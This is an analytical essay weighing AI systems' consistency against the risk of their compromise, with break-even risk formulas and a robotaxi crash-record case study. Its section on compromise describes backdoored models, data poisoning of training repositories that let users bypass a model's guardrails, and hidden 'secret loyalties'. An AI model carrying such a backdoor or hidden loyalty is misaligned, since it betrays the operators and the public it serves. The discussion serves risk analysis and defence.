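# When the Reliability Gains of AI Are Outweighed by the Risk of Compromise

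## What it means to prefer a predictable machine, and what compromise is

Companies and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI), or consider using it, for work long done by drivers, police officers, traders, plant operators and civil servants. Its promoters promise speed, lower cost and consistency, meaning that a machine responds to the same situation in the same way at any hour and with any person. Critics worry that replacing a thousand people with a thousand copies of one program lets an attacker or a dishonest supplier change all thousand from a single place. Promoters and critics can both be right about the same machine, so whether to use it depends on how a steady everyday gain compares with a rare and very large loss.

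The comparison starts from the *human baseline*, the rates of error and corruption among the people the system would replace. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should ask whether the human or the digital procedure works better, rather than hold the digital one to a standard of perfection. That seems fair, and the human baseline is worse than most organisations believe.

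### The case against human judgement

People tire, panic and take bribes. They also judge equivalent cases differently, and researchers have measured this in some detail. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) calls it "noise", meaning unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical.

The book's main example is an insurance company whose executives doubted that noise was much of a problem there. They wrote detailed descriptions of five typical cases for their underwriters, who set premiums, and five for their claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Each employee assessed two or three cases alone, without knowing that the study was about variability. This kind of study is called a noise audit. It measured the gap between two employees' figures for the same case as a percentage of their average. Most of the company's executives expected a gap of 10% or less,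 and 10% was also the median guess among 828 executives from various industries. The median gap was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. A 55% gap means that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700, and half the pairs of underwriters were further apart than that. One senior executive estimated that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

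The audit measured how much the quotes varied, not how accurate they were, because nobody knew the right premium. A machine that quoted $16,700 every time would have passed perfectly. Evidence on outcomes has to come from other studies, such as one of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Sunstein describes in the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023). In that study, an algorithm outperformed the judges. Using it, the strictest judges could have kept the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people.

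People also disagree with themselves. Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book *Noise*, reports that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. *Noise* also reports that, across 1.5 million court decisions, judges were more severe on days after the local football team had lost. Sunstein thinks the moral case for using an algorithm starts to look very strong if lives are at stake and the algorithm reduces both the noise and the bias of the human decision maker.

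Even before considering security, the argument for preferring a predictable machine is weaker because people can become more consistent. According to *Noise*, US federal sentencing guidelines cut the expected difference between two judges' sentences from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. Disparities rose again after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. So the right comparison for an AI system may be people with better rules, or the average of several people's independent judgements.

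The other concerns bribery. Giving a decision to a program removes the official who could be bribed, but the people who build the program can still be bribed. Albania created an AI "minister", Diella, to fight corruption in public procurement. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that a year later, the agency that had developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven and concerns the agency, not the software.

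### How consistent AI systems are

Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology (2022) that algorithms are "noise-free", meaning that they give the same answer whenever they are given the same problem. This is true of a fixed formula but only roughly true of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents. These models usually pick their words partly at random, and small numerical differences between runs can change the output even when that randomness is off.

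Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, fifty times for each of 29 questions, shuffling the order of the answers. On average 13.6% of the verdicts departed from the model's own majority verdict, and on the worst question 56% did. The answers were deliberately close in quality and both models are now old. Newer ones are steadier. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a single type of slight garbling in the text changed about 2% of a GPT model's decisions, against 12% for a Llama model under one such type. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared judges of research ideas: two AI models from different companies gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, and two human judges 44%. (Much of that gap comes from ties. Directly opposite verdicts were rare in both pairs, at about 7% and 10%.)

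AI models seem less consistent on longer tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service and research tasks, running each model five times per task. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which ability improved greatly. There is therefore more reason to expect consistency from a model giving a short verdict on a written case than from an agent that must take many steps in a row.

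### Reliability, predictability, security and good purpose

"Dependable" covers several properties that come apart in practice. *Reliability* is how seldom a system fails at its task under ordinary conditions. *Predictability* is how far the same situation brings the same response. Security is how well the system withstands people who want to change or seize what it does, and good purpose is whether the task deserves doing at all. (Usage varies. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as the umbrella term, call repeatable behaviour "consistency", and keep "predictability" for how well a system's stated confidence matches its results.)

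A system can be predictably wrong. Kahneman's example, in Issues in Science and Technology, is a program that forecasts crime from arrest records. If police arrest one group more readily than another, the program will repeat that skew every time it runs. A more accurate system can also be less predictable. Larger models are often more accurate than small ones, but Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were frequently as consistent or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to reach a solution and does not always take the same one.

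Neither property gives security. A lock that has opened smoothly for its owner ten thousand times may or may not also open for anyone with a bent wire, and its record with the owner is no evidence either way. For this sort of reason, Rabanser and colleagues study natural variation and accidental faults and leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements. They also leave out values, and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals its user never intended. A register that correctly lists a government's critics for arrest, and that no outsider can alter, has the first three properties but lacks the fourth, good purpose.

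A more predictable decision maker is also not obviously a better one. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the human judges let sympathy sway them. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner does not quite see this as a win for the model. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want them as judges.

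### What compromise is and how it happens

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that algorithms are unaffected by mood or temperature and make the same judgements "so long as the algorithm doesn't change". A system is *compromised* when someone without the right to do so has changed or taken over what it does. It may then be exactly as predictable as before while serving someone else.

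The most familiar route to compromise is intrusion from outside, in which an attacker steals a password or exploits a software flaw, then sends commands or replaces the program. A supplier or employee who builds or maintains the system already has access, and can leave a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour or access that stays inactive until someone supplies a particular signal or key. Ordinary testing will probably miss it, because testers don't know the signal and the system behaves well without it.

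*Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves, and it can be done remotely. *AI Integrity*, a report by the think tank IAPS, describes a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from those repositories, and the text later let users bypass its safety guardrails. IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage should be easier to notice because performance drops. The extreme form of subversion is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition of an AI system to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Secret loyalties matter most where the system holds public power.

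The last route is misuse by whoever lawfully holds control, which fits the definition of compromise less well. A police chief is authorized to command the department's robots, but only for certain purposes. A chief who sends them after a political rival exceeds that authority, so the system is compromised even though nobody broke into it. If the law allows the order, the system is not compromised, and the problem is the purpose it is used for. The distinction is less clear when the person in control can also rewrite the rules. Passwords and encryption do little against this kind of misuse because the order comes with valid credentials.

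### AI systems as insiders

Security departments have long dealt with a similar problem in people. An *insider* is a person or system whose authorised access could be used to harm the organisation that granted it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines the human insider slightly more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and notes that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". The paper compares insiders on five characteristics: whether the harm is intentional, how far an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider first becomes inclined to cause harm, and how much access the insider has.

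Most characteristics of human insider threats apply rather well to machines, though intention does not. The most dangerous human insiders are recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state, and a model with a backdoor is a close counterpart. The timing may differ. Most known human insiders turn against their organization after they join, which is why vetting before hiring catches so few of them, while a poisoned model is already compromised when it arrives. Any later update can also compromise a model.

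Martin and Mercer borrow four grounds for trusting someone from research on people: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. The argument for replacing people rests almost entirely on competence and consistency, and a good record on those two is little evidence of benign intentions or integrity. Such a record may even do harm, because users tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right and could then miss one very damaging falsehood.

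The comparison with people fails at scale, because a criminal needs to succeed only once to corrupt a hundred copies of a program. To corrupt a hundred officers, he must approach each of them, and any one may refuse or report the offer.

### Why copies agree, and why they fail together

In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, Adensamer and Klausner (2021) describe this difference in scale as "retail bias", the bias of one official, and "wholesale bias", that of an algorithm every official must use. Their example is a caseworker with an unconscious prejudice about the symmetry of people's eyebrows. At twelve cases a day and 250 working days a year, the prejudice affects about 3,000 people a year, some of whom may learn to ask for a different caseworker. If the same prejudice is built into software for thirty offices with ten caseworkers each, it affects up to 900,000 people a year, and they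 can't avoid it by switching caseworkers. These numbers measure *reach*, which is how many units, decisions or people one compromise can affect before someone stops it. Adensamer and Klausner wrote about bias, but the arithmetic is the same if the fault is deliberate.

Identical copies behave consistently because they share whatever determines their behaviour, so anything that alters the shared part alters every copy. No engineering effort can keep the consistency and wholly remove this shared vulnerability. If each of 1,000 officers independently has a 1% chance of working for a criminal gang in a given year, ten will on average, and the chance that thirty or more do at once is below one in a million. If the officers are instead 1,000 copies of one program, and the gang has a 1% chance each year of taking over that program, the average is still ten a year, so the two forces are equally corrupt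 by that measure. But in ninety-nine years out of a hundred none of the copies work for the gang, and in the remaining year all 1,000 do.

The assumption of independence makes people look safer than they are, because officers share commanders and habits, and bribery spreads through a station. Different AI models are not fully independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports correlated errors in a panel of AI judges. By a standard formula, if the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their averaged verdict is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent verdicts. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore worth about two independent ones. For exact copies of a model, ρ is close to 1, so a thousand copies are worth about one judge.

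Kahneman would reply that the shared part is also an advantage. He argued in Issues in Science and Technology that noise in people's judgements obscures their biases, whereas a biased algorithm has no such noise and is much easier to correct. This argument holds up well for ordinary wholesale bias, which shows up in the statistics of many decisions and can then be fixed for all 900,000 people with a single correction. It is weaker for compromise, because someone who plants a backdoor takes care that the statistics look normal until the day it is used. The channel that delivers the correction to every unit is also one of those an attacker would most like to control.

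A *common-cause failure* is the failure of many units at once from one shared cause, whether accidental or deliberate. Copies can fail together without any attacker, for example after a faulty update or the loss of a shared data source. Compromise, by contrast, requires someone to act without authorization, and it need not cause any visible failure, as when a single machine secretly passes information to a rival.

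Accidents are still some of the best evidence about reach. If a faulty update from one source stops every machine in a fleet within an hour, a malicious update could reach them all by the same path. An attack could do even more damage than the accident, because an attacker can choose when to strike, hide the compromise and obstruct repairs. But an accident doesn't show how likely an attacker is to gain control of that path, and without some estimate of that probability, no one can weigh the rare loss against the daily gain.

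## How to weigh frequent small gains against a rare large loss

It is hard to estimate the chance that someone will compromise a machine, but much easier to work out how high that chance would have to be before the machine stopped being worth using. This *break-even probability* is the yearly chance of compromise at which the expected loss equals the routine gain. Analysts use this method when they can't reliably estimate the threat itself. In 2007, for example, the research organisation RAND applied a break-even analysis to a US rule for travellers at land borders.

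### The break-even probability

Suppose an organisation must choose between people and a machine for the same work. To compare them, it needs five quantities, and it has to express all the harms in one unit, such as serious injuries.

- *H* is the harm that people do in a year through ordinary mistakes.
- *M* is the harm that the machine does in a year through ordinary mistakes.
- *K* is the expected yearly loss from corruption among the people.
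- *L* is the loss from one compromise of the machine.
- *p* is the probability that such a compromise happens in a given year.

Employing people leads to *H* + *K* harms a year on average, and using the machine leads to *M* + *pL*. The two are equal when *p* has the value

*p*\* = (*H* − *M* + *K*) / *L*

The difference *H* − *M* is the routine harm avoided. The machine does less harm on average than people do if the true probability is below *p*\*, and more if it is above.

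Suppose a service makes a million decisions a year. People would cause 100 serious harms making these decisions and a machine would cause 10, so the machine avoids 90 harms a year. Leaving human corruption aside, if a compromise would cause 9,000 harms, the machine breaks even when *p*, the annual probability of compromise, is 90 / 9,000, or 1%. If a compromise would cause 90,000 harms, the machine breaks even at 0.1%. It would take a hundred years without a compromise to make up for one of the smaller size, and a thousand years for one of the larger. No software has been running for a hundred years, so an operator has to estimate *p* from something other than a clean record.

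Human corruption raises the break-even point. Suppose 1,000 officials make the million decisions, each has a 1% chance of working for a criminal gang in a given year, and each corrupt official causes nine serious harms. Then *K* is 10 × 9 = 90 harms a year, and the break-even probability for the smaller compromise doubles to 2%. Critics of the machine who leave out *K* are assuming that human officials are never corrupt.

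The machine's promoters can cheat too, by choosing a poor workforce for the comparison. If better rules and training would cut the human figure from 100 harms to 40, the machine avoids only 30, and (again without corruption) the break-even probability falls to about 0.33%. AI companies also have difficulty choosing a baseline for their most advanced models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many of them now judge "marginal risk", the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, but they use different baselines, and human performance is only one of them.

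*L* is the hardest of the harm figures to estimate. It has to include all the harm done until someone stops the compromise, plus the harm done while the organisation finds and trains people to do the work again. Expressing every harm in a single unit also involves difficult choices that the totals don't show, such as how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death. For robotaxis, at least, crash records can supply *H* and *M*.

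### What correlation changes

The thousand officers and the thousand copies compared earlier both lose ten units a year on average, but the copies have a 1% chance of all being lost in the same year. For the officers, that chance is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is a decimal point followed by 1,999 zeros and a one.

The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is about 3 units for the officers and about 99 for the copies. For cases in between, if each of *n* units has a probability *q* of being lost, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *nq*(1 − *q*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Even a correlation of 0.01, such as one dishonest commander might produce, raises the officers' standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. Real police forces therefore lie between the two cases, though probably much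 nearer to the independent one.

Perhaps surprisingly, none of this alters the break-even probability so long as each turned unit does the same amount of damage. Let *g* be the routine harm avoided per unit, *d* the damage that one turned unit does, and *q* the chance that a given person is corrupt. With *n* units, the routine gain is *ng*, the expected loss from human corruption is *nqd*, and the loss from a compromise of every copy is *nd*. The number of units cancels out, leaving

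*p*\* = *g* / *d* + *q*

In the example, *g* is 0.09 and *d* is 9, so the break-even probability is 1% + 1% = 2%, as before. A fleet of ten thousand has the same break-even probability as a fleet of one thousand, because the routine gain and the possible loss both grow tenfold. Anyone who objects to the number of copies therefore needs a further reason.

### When losses grow faster than the number of units

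A rare large loss can do more damage than frequent small losses with the same average, because organisations can absorb small losses but not large ones. Imagine a city that loses an average of ten of its 1,000 units a year and can manage without up to 50 because the rest cover for them. If the risks are independent, the city will practically never lose more than 50 in a year, so the damage is close to zero. If all the units share one risk, the city loses all 1,000 once a century on average and cannot cover for 950 of them, which averages 9.5 uncovered units a year.

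Losses also grow faster than the number of compromised units when sound units limit the damage done by compromised ones. Honest police officers can report and arrest a corrupt colleague, but if the whole force is corrupt, nobody is left to make the arrest. Limited repair capacity has the same effect. If a company's engineers can restore twenty machines a day, they can fix twenty failed machines in a day but need fifty days to fix a thousand, so the last machines are out of use for fifty days instead of one.

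In a simple model, damage grows with the square of the number of units lost. The average squared loss is about 110 for the independent officers and 10,000 for the copies, so the copies are about ninety times worse even though the average loss is the same.

A shared risk can also be much safer than independent ones. If every unit holds the same secret, a thief who gets it from one unit gains nothing by breaking into the other 999. If each of a thousand people has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99.99%, compared with 1% for a program whose copies all share a single risk. Copies therefore look worst where an attacker wants to disable or command many units at once, and rather good where one compromised unit is enough to do all the damage.

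### Whether large losses deserve extra weight

Even after the analyst has counted all these effects in *L*, people disagree about whether 9,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 9,000 deaths one at a time. On the expected-value view, they aren't. If the true chance of the smaller compromise is 0.5% a year, it causes an average of 45 harms a year, and the machine still prevents 45 more harms a year than it causes. A government that rejects the machine because the 9,000 would come all together accepts 45 extra harms a year, and the people who suffer them are hurt just as much as they would be in a disaster.

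Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, makes this kind of argument about terrorism. It compares the risk to Americans with that from home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States, and concludes that terrorism outside war zones does too little damage to justify substantially more spending. Deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold before the risk bordered on unacceptable by established conventions. The reasoning is sound if past averages are a fair guide to the future. But a few decades of records will probably contain no example of a loss expected once in a century, so the average will understate the risk.

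Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide how to weigh rare large losses when setting limits on *societal risk*, the chance that one accident kills many people, and two neighbouring countries decided differently. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a university textbook chapter, gives the general form of these limits. The yearly probability of an accident with *n* or more deaths should be no higher than *C* / *n*^α, where *C* sets the overall strictness and α sets how fast the limit tightens as accidents get larger. With α = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely, which the textbook calls risk neutral. With α = 2, it must be a hundred times less likely, which gives large accidents extra weight.

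The Dutch criterion for industrial plants has *C* = 0.001 and α = 2. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a single point instead. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE issued for inspectors and has since withdrawn, treats this as a point on a line with α = 1. That gives *C* = 0.01, so the two criteria can be compared at other numbers of deaths.

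| Deaths in one accident | Dutch value, per year | British limit, extended with α = 1, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

The two columns differ a hundredfold at ten deaths and ten-thousandfold at a thousand, but they don't mean quite the same thing. A British plant below the limit must still reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch figures are reference values that officials weigh with other factors, and a plant may exceed them. Dutch national law no longer prescribes the curve, though authorities must still take the chance of ten or more deaths into account, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet on the country's new environment and planning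 law. The crowded, industrial province of South Holland kept the curve for its own permits in Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023).

The usual defence of α = 2 is that a disaster harms more than its direct victims. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note from a Dutch network of safety experts, describes the risk of many simultaneous deaths as a measure of social disruption. HSE's documents differ on whether large accidents should get extra weight. The withdrawn guidance says that research had questioned extra mathematical weight for them, and it tells inspectors to prefer the expected number of deaths. Yet HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites legal guidance under which "large numbers of people being killed in one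 go" should count in deciding whether a safety measure costs too much. Extra weight seems justified where it stands in for unmeasured disruption, but if *L* already includes the disruption, using α = 2 counts it twice.

TU Delft also describes a rule from Dutch flood protection that penalises spread directly, by limiting the expected number of deaths plus three standard deviations. Applied by analogy to the thousand officers and the thousand copies, which have the same average of ten, the rule gives about 19 for the officers and about 308 for the copies.

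The industrial limits should not carry over to AI unchanged. The break-even formula has the same shape as the British line, but its constant in the hypothetical example is 90, the number of harms avoided each year, while the British constant is 0.01. If the harms were deaths, the British line would allow a compromise with 9,000 victims about once in 900,000 years, and the break-even formula would allow it once in a hundred. The gap arises because HSE treats risks above its limit as unacceptable almost regardless of the benefits. That makes some sense for a chemical works whose neighbours bear the danger and get little of the profit, but less for an AI system that each year saves ninety of the people it endangers. HSE also warns that its figure may not be valid for very different risks. The choice of α does carry over. Someone who accepts the 1% threshold for 9,000 harms and also favours α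 = 2 should set the threshold for 90,000 at 0.01%, rather than the 0.1% that the plain calculation gives.

### Irreversible losses and tiny probabilities

An average over centuries offers little reassurance if the first disaster could end the run of years being averaged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe but recoverable disasters from permanent ones, such as extinction or a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. The formula partly accounts for permanence through *L*, which grows for as long as nobody can end the harm. If a compromise causes 9,000 harms a year for fifty years, *L* is 450,000, and the break-even probability drops from 1% to 0.02%.

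When a loss would be permanent, it is also worth waiting for information. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a machine's design contains a flaw that will lead to an irreversible loss of 9,000 harms, and that a year of testing would reveal the flaw. Deploying the machine at once carries an expected loss of 450 harms, while waiting a year would allow 90 harms that the machine would have avoided, so the wait is clearly worth it. If the operator could easily reverse the damage, or if the testing would reveal nothing, there would be little reason to wait.

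There is no agreed figure for how much extra weight permanence should carry beyond this. HSE lists the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations among the factors that have no generally agreed weight. The claim that a loss would be permanent also needs its own evidence. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, evidence for one step towards such a loss does not by itself support the later steps. For instance, evidence that a failure could spread widely does not by itself support the claim that every attempt to recover would fail.

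Very large losses can overwhelm everything else in the formula. If *L* is the death of eight billion people, a machine that saves 90 lives a year breaks even when its yearly chance of causing that loss is about one in 89 million. Nobody can show that a complex system is safer than that, so merely raising the possibility of extinction would rule out almost any machine. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The same reasoning can also favor the machine, because a promoter can reply that it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an equally terrible human act. The decision then depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure.

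In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE notes that rules guaranteeing everyone a fixed level of protection often lead to decisions based on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", causing needless alarm and expense. But HSE also believes that society rejects some risks because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely.

One practical answer is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Dutch plans of 2020 for zones around dangerous plants left out accidents expected less often than once in a billion years, and officials were still discussing whether to raise the cut-off to once in a hundred million. A cut-off keeps the calculation manageable, but it is arbitrary, and an analyst can push a danger below it by splitting one scenario into many less probable ones.

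Another approach is to set red lines, things nobody may do whatever the benefit, instead of multiplying probabilities by gains and losses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the use of red lines in AI safety to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line around an outcome ("no chance of a coup") has the same problem as before, since almost any action carries some tiny chance of that outcome. A red line works better around something an inspector can check, such as whether one person can command every unit.

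Most decisions about AI don't require a buyer to take a view on extinction. Thresholds of 1% or 0.1% a year are ordinary probabilities that a buyer can take seriously.

### Why the probability depends on the attacker

So far we have treated *p* as a property of the machine, like a bridge's chance of collapsing in a storm. US agencies that protect infrastructure from terrorists have often made a similar assumption. They multiplied threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) by consequence (the loss if it does). In our notation, threat times vulnerability is *p* and consequence is *L*.

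In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) argued that the formula's three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and that it ignores correlations among them. He also argued that the resulting risks do not add up properly and that the scores do not show how best to divide a defence budget.

That last fault alone can reverse a decision. Suppose that a program has an unrepaired flaw in half of all years. In those years there is a 4% chance of an attack, which would succeed 80% of the time. In the other years nobody attacks, and an attack would fail. An analyst who multiplies the average threat of 2% by the average vulnerability of 40% gets a risk of 0.8% a year, but the true risk is half of 4% × 80%, or 1.6%. If the break-even probability is 1% a year, the analyst approves a machine that does more harm than the people it replaces.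 Multiplying the averages understates the risk because attackers look for flaws and strike when they find one.

Cox objects more fundamentally to assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions instead of modelling how the opponent pursues a goal. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates the problem with experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking may avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the middle one. The experts' prediction would then be wrong because of the ranking itself. A less confident attacker may choose whichever attack is ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

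Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each death toll to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so a defender who follows it puts all the protection there.

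But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. If not, the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Brown and Cox calculate that heavy protection against B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while light protection against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The conventional analysis gives the wrong advice because it predicts the attacker's choice from what the defender knows instead of what the attacker knows. If the attacker could learn very little in advance, heavy protection against B would be the right choice.

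Brown and Cox think that curves of accident frequency against deaths are suitable for earthquakes and tornadoes but not for attackers who reason. This is a second reason not to apply the Dutch and British limits directly to the risk of compromise.

*How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* treats the defender's loss as part of the attacker's gain, so a larger *L* tends to bring a larger *p*. Suppose an attack on a fleet costs $10 million, has a 10% chance of success, and yields $50,000 for each machine taken. With 1,000 machines the prize is $50 million and the expected return is $5 million, which is less than the attack costs, so a criminal who cares about money stays away. With 10,000 machines the expected return is $50 million and the attack pays. The yearly chance of compromise rises from near zero to about 10%, even though the program is the same. The break-even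 probability is still 2%, so the larger fleet fails the test that the smaller one passes. An attacker who has to bribe people one by one doesn't get this advantage of scale.

The operator of a larger fleet can also afford better defences. If the operator of the 10,000 machines raised the cost of an attack above $50 million, the same criminal would again stay away. Cox recommends that the defender first predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose among the defences. To make these predictions, the defender needs some idea of what the attacker wants. The US National Academies' review of bioterrorism risk assessment describes models in which attackers seek to maximise whatever the defender seeks to minimise. That is plausible for some terrorists, but a gang that wants a ransom may prefer to do little damage, and a hostile state may pay far more for control of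 a police force than the machines could earn.

When the defender cannot tell what the attacker knows or wants, Brown and Cox suggest using a range of probabilities and choosing the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Suppose the chance of compromise in the original example could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% a year. At 5%, a compromise that causes 9,000 harms adds an average of 450 harms a year, far more than the 90 the machine avoids, so the people are the better choice under this rule. If the operator could reliably stop any compromise after 1,000 harms, the worst case would add an average of 50 a year, and the machine would be the better choice.

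## Robotaxis: fewer crashes, and fleets that stopped all at once

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Several companies run fleets in American and Chinese cities, and their crash records can be compared fairly directly with those of human drivers. Few other uses of AI allow such a direct comparison with people. Large numbers of robotaxis have also stopped at once, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Neither stoppage seems to have been an attack, but both give some idea of how many cars a single fault can affect.

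### The crash record

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. The comparison includes every such crash, whoever was at fault.

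| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

To estimate how often people crash, Waymo's researchers use police crash reports and official mileage figures from the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A Waymo car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has the same crashed-vehicle rate, but counting crashes for human drivers would make Waymo's rate look twice as high as theirs.

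People don't report every crash to the police, so the researchers raise the human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The researchers make no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. If 55 fewer serious crashes amounts to a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had three. A count that small can vary a lot by chance. If we treat the human rate as exact, the usual 95% confidence interval for three events puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end.

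The interval doesn't account for errors in the benchmark itself. For example, the benchmark isn't adjusted for time of day, and people crash more often late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers. They belong in it if the question is how robotaxis change today's roads, but a city choosing between robotaxis and sober professional drivers would need a stricter comparison. Waymo says nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed to make one.

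### What the critics dispute

The best-known attack on these figures is by the transport writer David Zipper. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, interviewed researchers who were unconvinced by them. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to Zipper almost point by point. (Its writer discloses that their wife works at Google.)

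Several of Zipper's objections have good answers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it was unfair to compare Waymo's cars, which drive mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, with human driving in general. But the benchmark already leaves out freeways, and city streets can be more dangerous per mile than the national average. Liu also said that researchers lacked the raw data for an unbiased analysis. But Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage for anyone to download, and the journalist Timothy Lee, whose team checks the crash reports, told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing from the crash statistics. Lee agreed that outside analyses would be more credible, but nobody else had taken on the work.

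Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, argued that robotaxis may injure fewer occupants partly because they carry fewer people. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is with an empty car. If a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one passenger the other half, it holds half a person on average, while an ordinary taxi with a driver and the same passengers holds one and a half. Koopman would therefore expect a robotaxi to do only a third as much harm to occupants even if it crashed just as often. That could explain some of the fall in injuries, but not the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags deploy in empty cars too. It also couldn't explain the 93% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians.

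The dispute over deaths is mostly about how to count them. In their first 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes, and the Waymo doesn't seem to have been at fault in either. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the motorcyclist. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, compared with one per about 80 million for American drivers.

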